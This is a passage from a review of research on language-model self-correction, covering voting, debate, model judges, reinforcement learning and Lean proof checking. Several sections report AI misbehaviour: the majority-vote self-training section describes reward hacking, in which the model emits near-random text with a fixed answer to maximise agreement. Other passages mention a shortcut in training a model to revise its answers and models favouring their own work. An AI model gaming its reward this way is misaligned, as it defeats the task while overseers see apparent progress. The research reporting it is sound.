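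Li writes that the hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek made eight repairs with hints and five without. The other two models fixed about half as many errors with a hint as without one. If their hints often pointed to the wrong step, the drop would fit Tyen and colleagues' finding that giving a model an error's location helps only when the location is fairly accurate.

### The same error in someone else's text

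A model that fails to correct an error may lack the knowledge to do so, or may have the knowledge and not use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these two cases by putting the same wrong answer either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continues. In the simplest example, the model corrects a user who writes that 1 + 1 is 3, but when its own reply begins with that answer, it ends the reply without correcting it.

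Tsui defines the blind spot as

blind spot = 1 − (share corrected in the model's reply) / (share corrected in the user's message)

A model that corrects 80 percent of errors in the user's message but only 20 percent of the same errors in its own reply has a blind spot of 75 percent. Across 14 open-weight models that were not trained as reasoning models, the average blind spot was 64.5 percent. The errors ranged from slips on trivial questions to faulty steps in solutions to hard mathematics problems.

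Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89.3 percent on average. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-14B went from 11.7 to 86.8 percent correct, slightly above the 84.3 percent it scored with reasoning on. So these models had the knowledge to correct most of the planted errors. But the benchmark contains only wrong answers, so it can't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right one.

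Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. Most examples in the usual instruction datasets contain no words such as "wait" or "however" that signal a change of course, while the median example in one dataset of reasoning-model output contains 170. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning-model output reduced its blind spot by 76 percent, even though almost none of them covered mathematics, the subject of the tests. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and some did slightly better on errors in their own text.

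The 64.5 percent figure comes from errors that Tsui planted. Tsui also showed models errors that they had made themselves and left uncorrected, this time in a user's message. The models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of these, so changing the apparent author usually didn't help with real mistakes. Tsui notes that the models may have lacked the knowledge to correct the rest.

The two conditions also differ in what the model is doing when it meets the error. When the error is in the user's message, the model starts a new turn in which it is supposed to respond to what it has just read, whereas when the error is in its own reply, the model is still continuing that reply. Tsui could not vary this difference separately from whose message contained the error.

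Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, came closer to isolating authorship. They inserted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's own reasoning and kept the problems on which the model did not correct it unprompted. They then asked the model to audit its work and name any wrong result. In the baseline, the claim appeared only in the model's reasoning. In the other conditions, an identical copy also appeared in a separate message, labelled as coming from the user, a calculator or a stored memory. The audit request was the same in every condition.

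The experiment covered 12 combinations of model and problem type, with 30 problems each. In ten combinations, at least one label significantly raised the share of responses that explicitly rejected the false claim, and the best label raised it by 23 to 93 percentage points. On logic puzzles, Llama-3.3-70B never rejected the claim when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning, but rejected it 93 percent of the time when it also appeared as a user's message. Claude Sonnet 4's rejection rate on arithmetic rose from 53 to 93 percent.

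Chen and colleagues tested whether repeating the claim would draw attention to it whatever the label, by adding a second copy that was still marked as the model's own thought. This raised the rate by only 6.7 points, which could be chance. Setting the claim apart from the surrounding text did raise the rate. With Qwen2.5-72B, the rate was 17 percent at baseline, 40 percent when markup with no stated author surrounded the copy, and 70 percent when the copy carried the memory label, so separation alone could account for almost half of the gain. Telling the model that its earlier thoughts might contain errors made it reject the claim less often.

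The labels barely changed the final answers. The models often recalculated and got the right result without mentioning the false claim, so the labels mainly affected whether they reported the error. Unreported errors still matter in scientific work, because someone may reuse a wrong intermediate value from a derivation whose last line is correct.

A separate test did find an effect on answers. On arithmetic problems that Qwen2.5-72B had solved correctly, the model adopted a false claim in its final answer about 83 percent of the time when the claim appeared in its own reasoning, compared with at most 3.3 percent when the claim came from outside. But when the outside source was a stored memory, adding a one-sentence instruction to treat the memory as true raised the rate from 3.3 to 70 percent.

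The effect was weaker in models that already did well without a label. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, rejected the claim in every trial, though Chen and colleagues ran only 10 to 13 per condition. Along with Tsui's results, this suggests that reasoning training removes much of the difference between how a model treats its own text and how it treats other people's, at least for planted errors that are easy to verify.

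### When checking is easier than answering

A model can improve on its first answer without outside help only if its judgment of answers adds something to its ability to produce them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call this the generation-verification gap. They define it as

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

Here f is the model that produces answers and g is the model that checks them. J is the average score, and û_g is the rating that g gives each answer. The function w turns that rating into a weight, and f[w(û_g)] is f's answers after weighting. In self-correction, f and g are the same model. In the simplest version, the model keeps the answers it rates highly and discards the rest. The gap is then the accuracy of the answers it keeps minus the accuracy of all its answers.

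Suppose a model gives 100 answers to a question and 40 are right. When it checks them, it keeps 30 of the right answers and 15 of the 60 wrong ones. Of the 45 it keeps, 66.7 percent are right, so the gap between accuracy after and before checking is 26.7 points. A more lenient model might keep 80 percent of both the right and the wrong answers. It keeps 32 right answers instead of 30, but also 48 wrong ones, so its accuracy is still 40 percent and the gap is zero. Checking raises accuracy only if the model keeps a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones.

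Song and colleagues measured the gap on 288 four-by-four sudoku puzzles. As with Boolean satisfiability, checking a finished grid is much easier than filling one in. Qwen2-72B solved 8.8 percent of the puzzles, and 25.8 percent of the grids it kept after checking were correct, a gap of 17 points. The three smaller Qwen2 models had gaps of about zero, so a task that is easy to check in principle can still be too hard for a particular model to check.

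On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, Qwen2-72B answered 41.5 percent correctly, but the gap was below one point for all the Qwen2 models. To check a factual answer, a model usually has to rely on the same memory that produced it, whereas a sudoku grid contains everything needed to test it. If a model misremembers the density of lead, asking whether it is sure gives it no new information about lead.

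A model can recognise a fact that it can't recall. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open-weight models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tested them throughout training. The models learned to recognise a correct statement before they could produce the answer themselves. After seeing a fact more times, they could usually do both.

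Davidson and colleagues found the same pattern in commercial models by comparing well-documented facts with obscure ones. GPT 5.4 was right half the time when asked for the score of a basketball game from around 2013. When the researchers proposed a score, it accepted the correct one 80 percent of the time and rejected an incorrect one 88 percent of the time. If it judged a correct and an incorrect score independently, it would accept only the correct one 70 percent of the time (0.80 × 0.88), only the incorrect one 2.4 percent of the time (0.20 × 0.12), and both or neither in the remaining cases. More reasoning effort did not meaningfully improve recall or overall checking.

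These results are compatible with the near-zero gaps on Natural Questions. Song and colleagues had models judge their own answers, which helps only if one of those answers is right, while Davidson and colleagues supplied the right answer. A model reviewing its own draft is in the situation Song and colleagues tested, and a model choosing between two published values is in the one Davidson and colleagues tested.

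Davidson and colleagues also replaced some of the invented facts with new versions. The models gave the new answer when asked the question, but still accepted the old answer as correct when someone proposed it. A model checking a manuscript could likewise accept an outdated measurement, even if it would give the current value when asked directly.

Song and colleagues also found that, with the same checker, the gap shrank as the answering model grew larger. They attribute this to larger models making errors that are harder to detect. Li gives a similar explanation, based on far fewer models. But a more accurate model also leaves less room for improvement, which alone would shrink the gap.

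### Finding a counterexample

Some answers are harder to check than to produce. A program is correct only if it works on every valid input, so refuting one means finding an input where it fails. Scientific laws are similar. Someone who has tested the Kidd–Fogg formula up to 90° has to think of trying 150° to find that it fails there.

In *Can Language Models Falsify?*, Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called REFUTE from 324 subtly wrong programs that people had submitted to programming contests. Half the programs had passed at least 17 tests before failing. The researchers gave the model the problem and the faulty program, and asked it to write code that produced a valid input on which the program gave the wrong output. They then ran the faulty program and a correct one on that input and compared the results.

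The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini on its high setting, found a counterexample for fewer than 9 percent of the programs, though its contest rating implied that it could solve about 48 percent of the same problems from scratch. Letting it run code while it searched did not help. When it could also see a correct solution, it reached 9.3 percent, so lacking the right answer was not the main obstacle.

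The gap between 9 percent for refuting and 48 percent for solving overstates how much harder refuting is. The 48 percent was estimated from ratings, not measured by having the model solve the problems. Sinha and colleagues also chose wrong programs that had passed many tests and removed 58 that failed on randomly generated inputs, so the remaining faults were unusually hard to find.

Those scores also belong to models from early 2025, so they don't show what current models can do. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), published in October, still cites them and gives no newer REFUTE score. Training appears to improve the skill. *Learning to Disprove* (2026) describes a model trained on theorems with one assumption removed, which often makes them false. The model had to produce a counterexample that the proof checker Lean would accept. It solved substantially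 more counterexample problems than existing models did, including some that involved finding errors in the steps of a proof.

### Preferring one's own work

A model that can't see what is wrong with its draft might still recognise a better version when shown one. But in a correction loop, a model biased towards its own work could keep its draft even after receiving a better one. Greater capability may not solve this problem. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models in which Jinming Yang and colleagues found that more advanced models were no less biased towards their own work, and could be more so.

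Such a bias would do the most harm where people still do better work than models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a November test of six models on work that the research group Epoch AI does itself. None of them met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two that lead its index of model capabilities. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round, which included tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects. The leaders in that round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 percent on average. On work like this, a model that favoured its own version could often reject a better one.

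## Votes, model judges and training as substitutes for ground truth

When the right answer is unknown, researchers need another way to choose which of a model's answers to keep. They have tried taking a vote among several answers, having models debate, asking a judge model for a grade, and training models to check their own work. All four can raise accuracy, but researchers usually need some known answers to tell whether they do.

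### Taking a vote

In self-consistency, a researcher asks one model the same question several times, with some randomness in its word choice, and takes the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning behind it. With this method, *GSM8K* scores rose by 17.9 points in the original tests, according to *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026).

Suppose a model has a 60 percent chance of answering a question correctly, and we sample it five times. The chance that at least three samples are right is

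10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.683

Suppose a model answers a question five times independently, and the most common answer is chosen. If each sample has a 60 percent chance of being right and all the wrong samples agree on one answer, the vote is right about 68 percent of the time. If each sample has only a 40 percent chance, the vote is right about 32 percent of the time, which is worse than a single sample.

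The result changes if the model still has a 40 percent chance of being right on each sample but never gives the same wrong answer twice. The right answer then wins whenever at least two of the five samples are right, which happens 66 percent of the time. Voting favours whichever answer the model gives most often, so the right answer can win without a majority.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, prove a general version of this. Let K be the number of possible answers and Δ the right answer's lead over the most popular wrong one, as a difference in probability. Once the number of independent samples, N, exceeds K/Δ², the vote is right with a probability of at least

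1 − exp(−N × (Δ/√K − 1/√N)²)

This bound approaches certainty as the number of samples, N, grows. It is cautious, and with four options and a lead of 20 points it applies only above 100 samples. The proof assumes that the right answer is the most likely one. If a wrong answer is the most likely, more samples make the vote more likely to choose it.

A model's average score doesn't show whether voting would help on a given question. A model that scores 60 percent on a test might have a 60 percent chance of answering each question correctly, and voting would then help. But if it always gets the same 60 percent of the questions right and the rest wrong, voting would change nothing.

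Real models repeatedly give the same wrong answer to many questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate course collected from GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions of it, with 50 samples per question in each run. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, at least 80 percent of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77 percent of cases. The agreed answer was wrong in 48 percent of those cases. GPT-4.1 mini's samples agreed less often, but it was slightly more accurate.

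Some of this agreement came from the order of the options rather than the science. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer kept the same content on only 35 percent of them. Asking the model to reason in writing first reduced the share of its high-agreement answers that were wrong from 39 to 28 percent. In a check on newer models, 36 percent of Claude Opus 4.7's high-agreement answers were wrong, though the check covered only 48 questions and some GPQA answer keys may be wrong. Agreement was more useful for deciding when to stop sampling. A rule that stopped once the answers settled needed 60 percent fewer samples without making more errors.

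### Votes among different models

Models from different developers might outvote a model that keeps repeating the same mistake. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, tested this by comparing three ways to choose among 12 answers per problem from Qwen3-235B. The first took the most common answer. In the second, the model graded its own answers and kept the best. In the third, models from different developers each solved the problem once, without seeing the 12 answers, and their most common answer decided which of the 12 to keep.

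| Way of choosing | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common of the 12 | 36.7% | 65.4% | 33.3% |
| Model grades its own answers | 30.0% | 62.2% | 26.3% |
| Vote of different models | 56.7% | 72.6% | 35.9% |
| Perfect choice from the 12 | 56.7% | 79.1% | 53.0% |

AIME and OlympiadBench are tests of competition mathematics. On AIME, voting across different models picked a right answer whenever there was one among the 12, although the test has only 30 problems. Self-grading did worst on all three tests, consistent with the weak self-checking described in earlier sections. The GPQA scores are not far above guessing, so the small gain there is weak evidence about voting on science questions.

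Liu also measured how often a panel of four models was right when it was unanimous. The panel was unanimous on 85 percent of a set of 500 mathematics problems, and 99.5 percent of those answers were right. On GPQA, only 76.9 percent of the unanimous answers were right. These figures imply that the panel agreed on about 26 of the 198 questions and was wrong on six of them. A vote cannot detect these six errors because all four models gave the same answer. In one, every model reported a thermochemical quantity in the unit that textbooks use by default. In another, every model linked an absorption line in a spectrum to its most common astronomical source.

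A panel can also do worse than its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports 84.3 percent accuracy for a vote of 15 models and 90.5 percent for the best one alone. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. Users need known answers to identify the best model.

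### Debate

In a debate, several models answer a question, read each other's answers and reasoning, and answer again. A vote after the last round usually decides the result. Unlike voting alone, debate allows a sound argument from one model to change the others' answers.

Debate also uses more answers, so a fair test has to compare it with voting over the same number of answers. Huang and colleagues made this comparison with three copies of GPT-3.5 on GSM8K. A single answer was right 76.7 percent of the time.

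| Answers used | Debate | Voting |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | – | 82.5% |
| 6 | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| 9 | 83.0% | 88.2% |

With nine answers, voting beat debate by 5.2 points. Debate improved on a single answer, but voting among three answers gave most of that gain.

Choi and colleagues found much the same with newer models and seven kinds of question. Five copies of Llama-3.1-8B averaged 62.0 percent accuracy answering alone and 72.4 percent with a vote. The best form of debate reached 69.9 percent, despite generating more answers.

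They explain this with a model of debate in which each participant counts the answers it sees and adjusts its beliefs accordingly. The group pulls its members towards or away from the right answer, depending on whether most of them already hold it. On average the two effects cancel, so a participant's expected belief in the right answer stays the same from round to round. This result assumes that participants respond only to how many others hold an answer, not to how good their arguments are. Debate is supposed to help because good arguments are more persuasive than bad ones. The experiments suggest that the models responded too weakly to good arguments for debate to help, at least in these tests.

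Copies of one model may have too little to disagree about. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, therefore ran debates among different small open-weight models from 11 developers. They compared debate in 80 three-model teams with voting among the same models, using nine answers per question for both methods. Debate scored 88.4 percent and voting 89.4 percent, and the gap was about as large on a second set of questions. Four-model teams showed no clear difference between the two methods.

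In the transcripts, debating models changed wrong answers to right ones about twice as often as they changed right answers to wrong ones, and nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange. Voting still did at least as well, and debate processed 3.4 times as much text. Ferreira and colleagues also found a fault that may affect other studies. Some debates grew longer than some models could read, and those models returned blank answers, which were counted as wrong. In one comparison with voting, this fault accounted for nearly all of debate's 1.8-point deficit.

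Other recent comparisons mostly agree. *PACE* (2026) summarises several, including one by Tran and Kiela in which a single model matched or beat debate when both could use the same amount of reasoning. In another, by Nguyen and colleagues, voting did as well as debate or better in 93 percent of settings. However, *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) notes that with equal budgets, debate can do better at some budget sizes and voting at others, and *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* reports a slight average advantage for debate. Most of these tests use questions with short answers that are easy to count. Debate may have more to offer for draft papers, which can't be settled by a simple vote, but these experiments don't test that.

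### Errors that models share

Unlike a vote, a judge model can assess long pieces of text. A model is a poor choice to judge its own work, since *Verification Mirage* (2026) reports that, on questions about medical images, each of six models was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than those of other models. Using a different model as the judge avoids this problem only to the extent that its mistakes differ from those of the model it judges.

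Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often different models make the same errors. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a second dataset of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, they chose the same wrong option 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

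Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) used other models' answers to estimate how tempting each question's wrong options were. After accounting for this, pairs among their 38 models still shared more errors than expected across ten benchmarks.

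They also looked for a way to identify pairs of models whose errors are independent. To estimate how similar two models' texts are in structure, they measured how much better a compression program could shorten the texts together than apart, adjusting for the mix of characters used. The excess of shared errors was about half as large in the least similar pairs as in the most similar ones. Differences in meaning showed no such pattern. Choosing models by company name or by how different their answers sound may therefore do little to make their errors independent.

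Shared errors predictably distort a judge's grades. Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each company as a judge, with its own answers as the answer key. The judges overrated weaker models, because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own, and underrated stronger models, because they rejected right answers on questions they had got wrong themselves. Such a judge would be least reliable for research beyond its own knowledge.

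A panel of judges helps less than its size suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, express the loss as an effective number of judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. The errors of ten judges based on small open-weight models had an average correlation of 0.21, which makes the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges.

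The strongest judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, had to pick the better of two answers in 400 cases. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. When one was wrong, each of the others was also wrong roughly 60 percent of the time, 7.7 times as often as if their errors were independent. A majority vote raised accuracy only to 93.3 percent.

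Some of this overlap may come from mistakes in the answer keys, since a wrong key counts every model that answers correctly as making the same error. But the same problem arises in science whenever an accepted result is wrong. Models can also share errors when the correct answer is not in doubt, as when three models all missed the same term in a physics calculation described later.

Hossain and colleagues found that adding five weaker judges to six strong ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8, because the two groups made different mistakes. But independent errors help only if the judges are accurate enough, and the mixed panel was right 91.5 percent of the time, slightly less often than the three strong judges together.

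Changing how judges check may help more. *Theoria* (2026) compares a system that checks each step of a solution with two models that judge the solution as a whole. The methods were similarly precise but failed on largely different problems, and together they caught 87 percent of the errors. When they disagree, though, someone still has to decide which is right.

### Teaching a model to revise

Unlike the methods described so far, reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The model produces answers, a scoring rule rewards some of them, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. If the reward depends on how well the model revises, the model can learn when to change an answer.

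*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar et al., 2024) introduced SCoRe, a method for training a model to correct its own answers. The model answered each problem twice, with no new information in between, and an answer key determined the reward. The model could take a shortcut by giving its best answer first and then repeating it. To prevent this, the first stage of training improved the second answers while keeping the first ones close to the original model's. A later stage added a bonus for correcting an error and a penalty for changing a right answer to a wrong one.

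Before training, a second attempt lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy on competition mathematics from 52.6 to 41.4 percent. After training, a second attempt raised it from 60.0 to 64.4 percent. Most of the difference came from the harm rate, the share of right answers that the model changed to wrong ones, which fell from about 30 percent to about 2 percent. The recovery rate, the share of wrong answers that it corrected, rose only from about 10 to 15 percent.

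The trained model revises without an answer key, so this counts as intrinsic self-correction. But like the gates in Zhang's study, it learned when to revise by training on problems with known answers, and the results don't show whether the skill carries over to research questions unlike any in the training data.

### Models that grade their own proofs

Grading a proof requires checking the argument, not just the final answer, because faulty reasoning can lead to a true statement. DeepSeek trained DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025, to write proofs in ordinary mathematical language and to grade them. Human experts first marked proofs of competition problems as wrong, partly right or right. DeepSeek then trained a verifier to predict these marks and describe any faults.

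A verifier could still give a bad proof the right mark while inventing the fault. DeepSeek therefore trained another model on experts' assessments of the verifier's reports, to check whether the faults it described were real. With this model's ratings in the reward, the average quality score of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1. These scores come from a trained model, so they are not a measured error rate.

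The proof-writing model was then rewarded both for good proofs and for grading its own proofs accurately, so it received less reward if it claimed that a bad proof was perfect. In later rounds, repeated checks by the verifier replaced the experts' marks on new proofs. The system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a notoriously hard competition for university students. This result is good evidence that a model can learn to check proofs well in a field where experts agree on what a valid proof is. But the standard it learned came from those experts, and any consistent mistakes by the verifier could enter the training data in later rounds.

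Verifiers can also be too strict. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) describes prompts that helped small models find most of the errors in faulty proofs. Some of these prompts also led the models to reject as many as 37.3 percent of correct proofs. In a correction loop, each false alarm would send a correct proof back for rewriting, where the model could introduce an error. Combining several specialised prompts was meant to reduce false alarms, but finding the combination again required proofs whose correctness was already known.

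### Rewarding the majority answer

A more ambitious idea is to train a model without known answers. If the model is somewhat better at picking out right answers than at producing them, it could pick out its best answers, learn from them and repeat the process. Song and colleagues tried this and found that this advantage, called the generation-verification gap, fell to about zero within a handful of rounds, whatever the size of the model, after which the model could learn nothing more from its own judgment. Its answers also became less varied.

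Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used votes in place of the model's judgment. They had Qwen2.5-Math-7B answer each mathematics problem 32 times, treated the most common answer as correct, and rewarded every answer that matched it. For comparison, they trained the same model with the real answers.

The early results were strong. At its best, the self-trained model was about twice as accurate as the original on competition problems outside its training data. With two of the three training sets, it matched the model trained on real answers. With the third and largest, DAPO (17,398 problems), it reached about 75 percent of that model's final performance. These gains are plausible if the majority answer was usually right at the start, because the reward would then have gone mostly to correct answers.

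With longer training on DAPO, the self-trained model's accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the model trained on real answers kept improving. The self-trained model had started to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. Its reward jumped because 32 identical answers always match the majority. The same collapse occurred on a second training set after more than two passes through the problems.

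Shafayat and colleagues point out that this behaviour is a perfect solution to the task they set, because the reward measures only agreement. Anyone watching only the reward would have thought the model was improving just as it stopped doing mathematics. They suggest stopping training when accuracy peaks, which a small set of problems with known answers can reveal.

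## Feedback from proof checkers, running code and experiments

A proof checker, a running program or a measurement can reject an answer that every copy of a model rates as correct, because its result, unlike a majority vote, does not depend on the model's judgments. But each settles a narrower question than the one a scientist usually wants answered.

| Source of feedback | What it establishes | What it leaves open | Main cost | Time for one result |
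|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The formal statement follows from the axioms | Whether the formal statement means what its author intended | Writing out every step | Seconds for a short proof, hours for the largest |
| Running code | The program gives this output for these inputs | Whether the program does what the paper describes, and what the output means | Computing time and writing the tests | Seconds to days |
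| Laboratory experiment | What the instruments recorded under these conditions | What caused the reading | Staff, materials and equipment | Often days to months |

### How a proof checker works

Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, statements and proofs so precisely that a computer can check every step. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, the author first has to define an even number as one that equals 2m for some whole number m. The author then takes two even numbers, 2j and 2k, and gives j + k as the number whose double is their sum. A small program called the kernel checks that this follows from the definition and the rules of arithmetic. If the author gives j + 2k instead, Lean rejects the proof and reports the step that failed.

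In Lean, an author can leave a gap by writing "sorry" in place of a proof, or can assume extra axioms. Lean can list the axioms that any theorem depends on, so a reader can confirm that a proof has no gaps and uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

Revision cannot lower accuracy when Lean checks the proofs. The model revises only while Lean rejects its proof and stops at the first one Lean accepts, so the harm rate is zero. Oracle labels have the same effect, but they require someone to know the answer in advance, while Lean requires only the statement to be proved.

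A model can therefore fail many times and still produce a valid proof. If each independent attempt has a 1 percent chance of producing one, the chance of at least one success is 63 percent after 100 attempts and 99.3 percent after 500. If the check sometimes passed wrong work, extra attempts would also make it more likely that an error is accepted.

In practice a model may repeat a mistake, so its attempts are not independent. More attempts also can't prove a false statement. Lean rejects bad proofs of true statements and every attempted proof of a false one, so the model can't tell from a rejection alone whether to change the proof or the statement.

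### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, which took Wiles about a year to repair.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes how dozens of agents, all running an internal Claude model, wrote a complete Lean proof of the theorem in 11 days in August 2026. They followed a simplified version of Wiles's argument. The proof contains about 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines, and the model produced about six billion tokens (word fragments) to write it. People occasionally suggested priorities but wrote no mathematics except the one-line statement of the goal.

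The agents divided the proof into small statements, each resting on simpler ones. Before they tried to prove a statement, other agents usually checked whether it was true as written. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the run, records errors in these reviews. On the last morning, an agent approved a false lemma. Another agent found a counterexample by computing a case that the first had only argued about. Two days earlier, agents had found a false statement at 10:10 a.m., corrected it, and finished that branch of the proof by 12:54 p.m. The model's judgment was as fallible here as in the experiments on unaided revision, but its mistakes only delayed the work because Lean's checks kept them out of the finished proof.

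Even with a perfect check, the agents in earlier attempts lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that records which statements depend on which and helps agents choose what to prove next.

The platform checked each theorem separately, assuming that the statements the theorem depended on were true. After the run, the team therefore rebuilt everything as a single project, which takes almost six hours on 96 processor cores. A separate tool confirmed that the final statement matched a reference version. A second checker, written independently in another programming language, also accepted the proof.

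### Errors that readers had missed

Formal checking can also correct proofs written by people. Finite simple groups are the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and the proof of their classification is probably the longest that people have ever written, at about 15,000 pages by around 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announces a complete Lean version of 43.1 million lines, which staff at Axiom Math and dozens of AI agents produced in 24 days.

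The translation exposed many problems in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as typos or omitted conditions, but 34 were noteworthy. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. According to Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a key claim in Walter's 1986 proof of that theorem is false, and the counterexample is PSL₂(49), a group of 58,800 elements. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues describe proving the theorem a different way. Huxiu reports that the repair needed a new theorem, which the Axiom team worked out with the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon.

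The classification was right, but a published reason for part of it was wrong, and specialists had not corrected it in 40 years. A human reader can accept a plausible claim without a proof, but Lean requires one, and the published reason cannot be proved because PSL₂(49) is a counterexample.

Lean has also helped find an error in physics. Joseph Tooby-Smith of the University of Bath used it to try to formalize a widely cited 2006 paper on the two-Higgs-doublet model, an extension of the standard theory of particle physics. Newsbomb's *Για πρώτη φορά, υπολογιστής εντοπίζει σφάλμα σε σημαντική μελέτη φυσικής* reports that the paper gave a condition as sufficient for stability, and that Tooby-Smith found a case that meets the condition but is not stable. The error undermines the paper's theorem, though Tooby-Smith thinks it is unlikely to overturn later work that cites the paper.

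This method is harder to apply to theoretical physics, because physicists often leave out details that Lean requires and there is much less formalized physics to build on. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who works on formal proof, estimates in the same article that the field needs a million lines of formalized physics.

Both large projects in mathematics started from proofs that people had already written, so they are strong evidence that models can translate and repair a proof with Lean's help, but weaker evidence that they can find one. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports that Axiom's system has sometimes produced a complete, checked proof of an open research problem in about 24 hours with no human help.

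### Whether the theorem is the one that was meant

In Axiom's system, the model itself translates the problem from ordinary language into Lean. The kernel checks the proof against that translation, but it cannot check whether the translation matches the original problem. Suppose a model tries to state Fermat's Last Theorem but writes "for every whole number n greater than 2 and less than 3". No such n exists, so any claim about every such n is true. Lean would accept a proof of a few lines, which would establish nothing about Fermat's equation.

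Real mismatches between the formal theorem and the announced one are subtler. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had proved the existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory, the framework physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces. "Existence" here means the theory is well defined mathematically, without approximations. A committee of five physicists reviewed the proof. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, write that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, but that the hard question is whether it proves the announced theorem. OpenAI's first formal theorem was slightly too weak to show that the theory in question was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's proof passed them.

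This human check took about two weeks. The formalization had taken longer. OpenAI's announcement, as *Secret Unified Physics Slop* quotes it, dates the ordinary-language proof to September 9 and the completed Lean version to October 16. The physicists could be confident of the result before they fully understood the reasons for it. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the committee declared itself satisfied on November 10 while saying "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page ordinary-language proof.

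People can disagree about what a proof shows even when it is valid and its statement has been carefully checked. The existence of Yang–Mills theory is part of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a large reward. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a critic's blog post, argues that the official description of the problem excludes the kind of existence proof that OpenAI produced, unless other techniques also establish further properties of the theory. Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten wrote that description. Jaffe sits on the committee that approved the result, and Witten told Mint that the result was a very important milestone. A proof checker cannot determine what the prize was meant to reward, though Jaffe's and Witten's views carry some weight on that question.

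The formal proof can also differ from the paper that accompanies it. On September 8, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge later found that the Lean code and the paper did not match. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs. In that case the theorem is still proved, but Lean never checked the argument in the paper.

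A theorem's name can also mislead readers about what was proved. The Fermat project names some theorems after well-known results, such as Ribet's, but proves only the special cases it needs. Its documentation warns readers not to cite these as the general theorems.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) counts 722 papers in OpenAI's October release, about 45 percent of which include some Lean code. Three papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error. Xena advises readers to run certain tests on AI-written Lean code before relying on it, and notes that nobody had yet done this systematically for OpenAI's release.

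### A false theorem that passed

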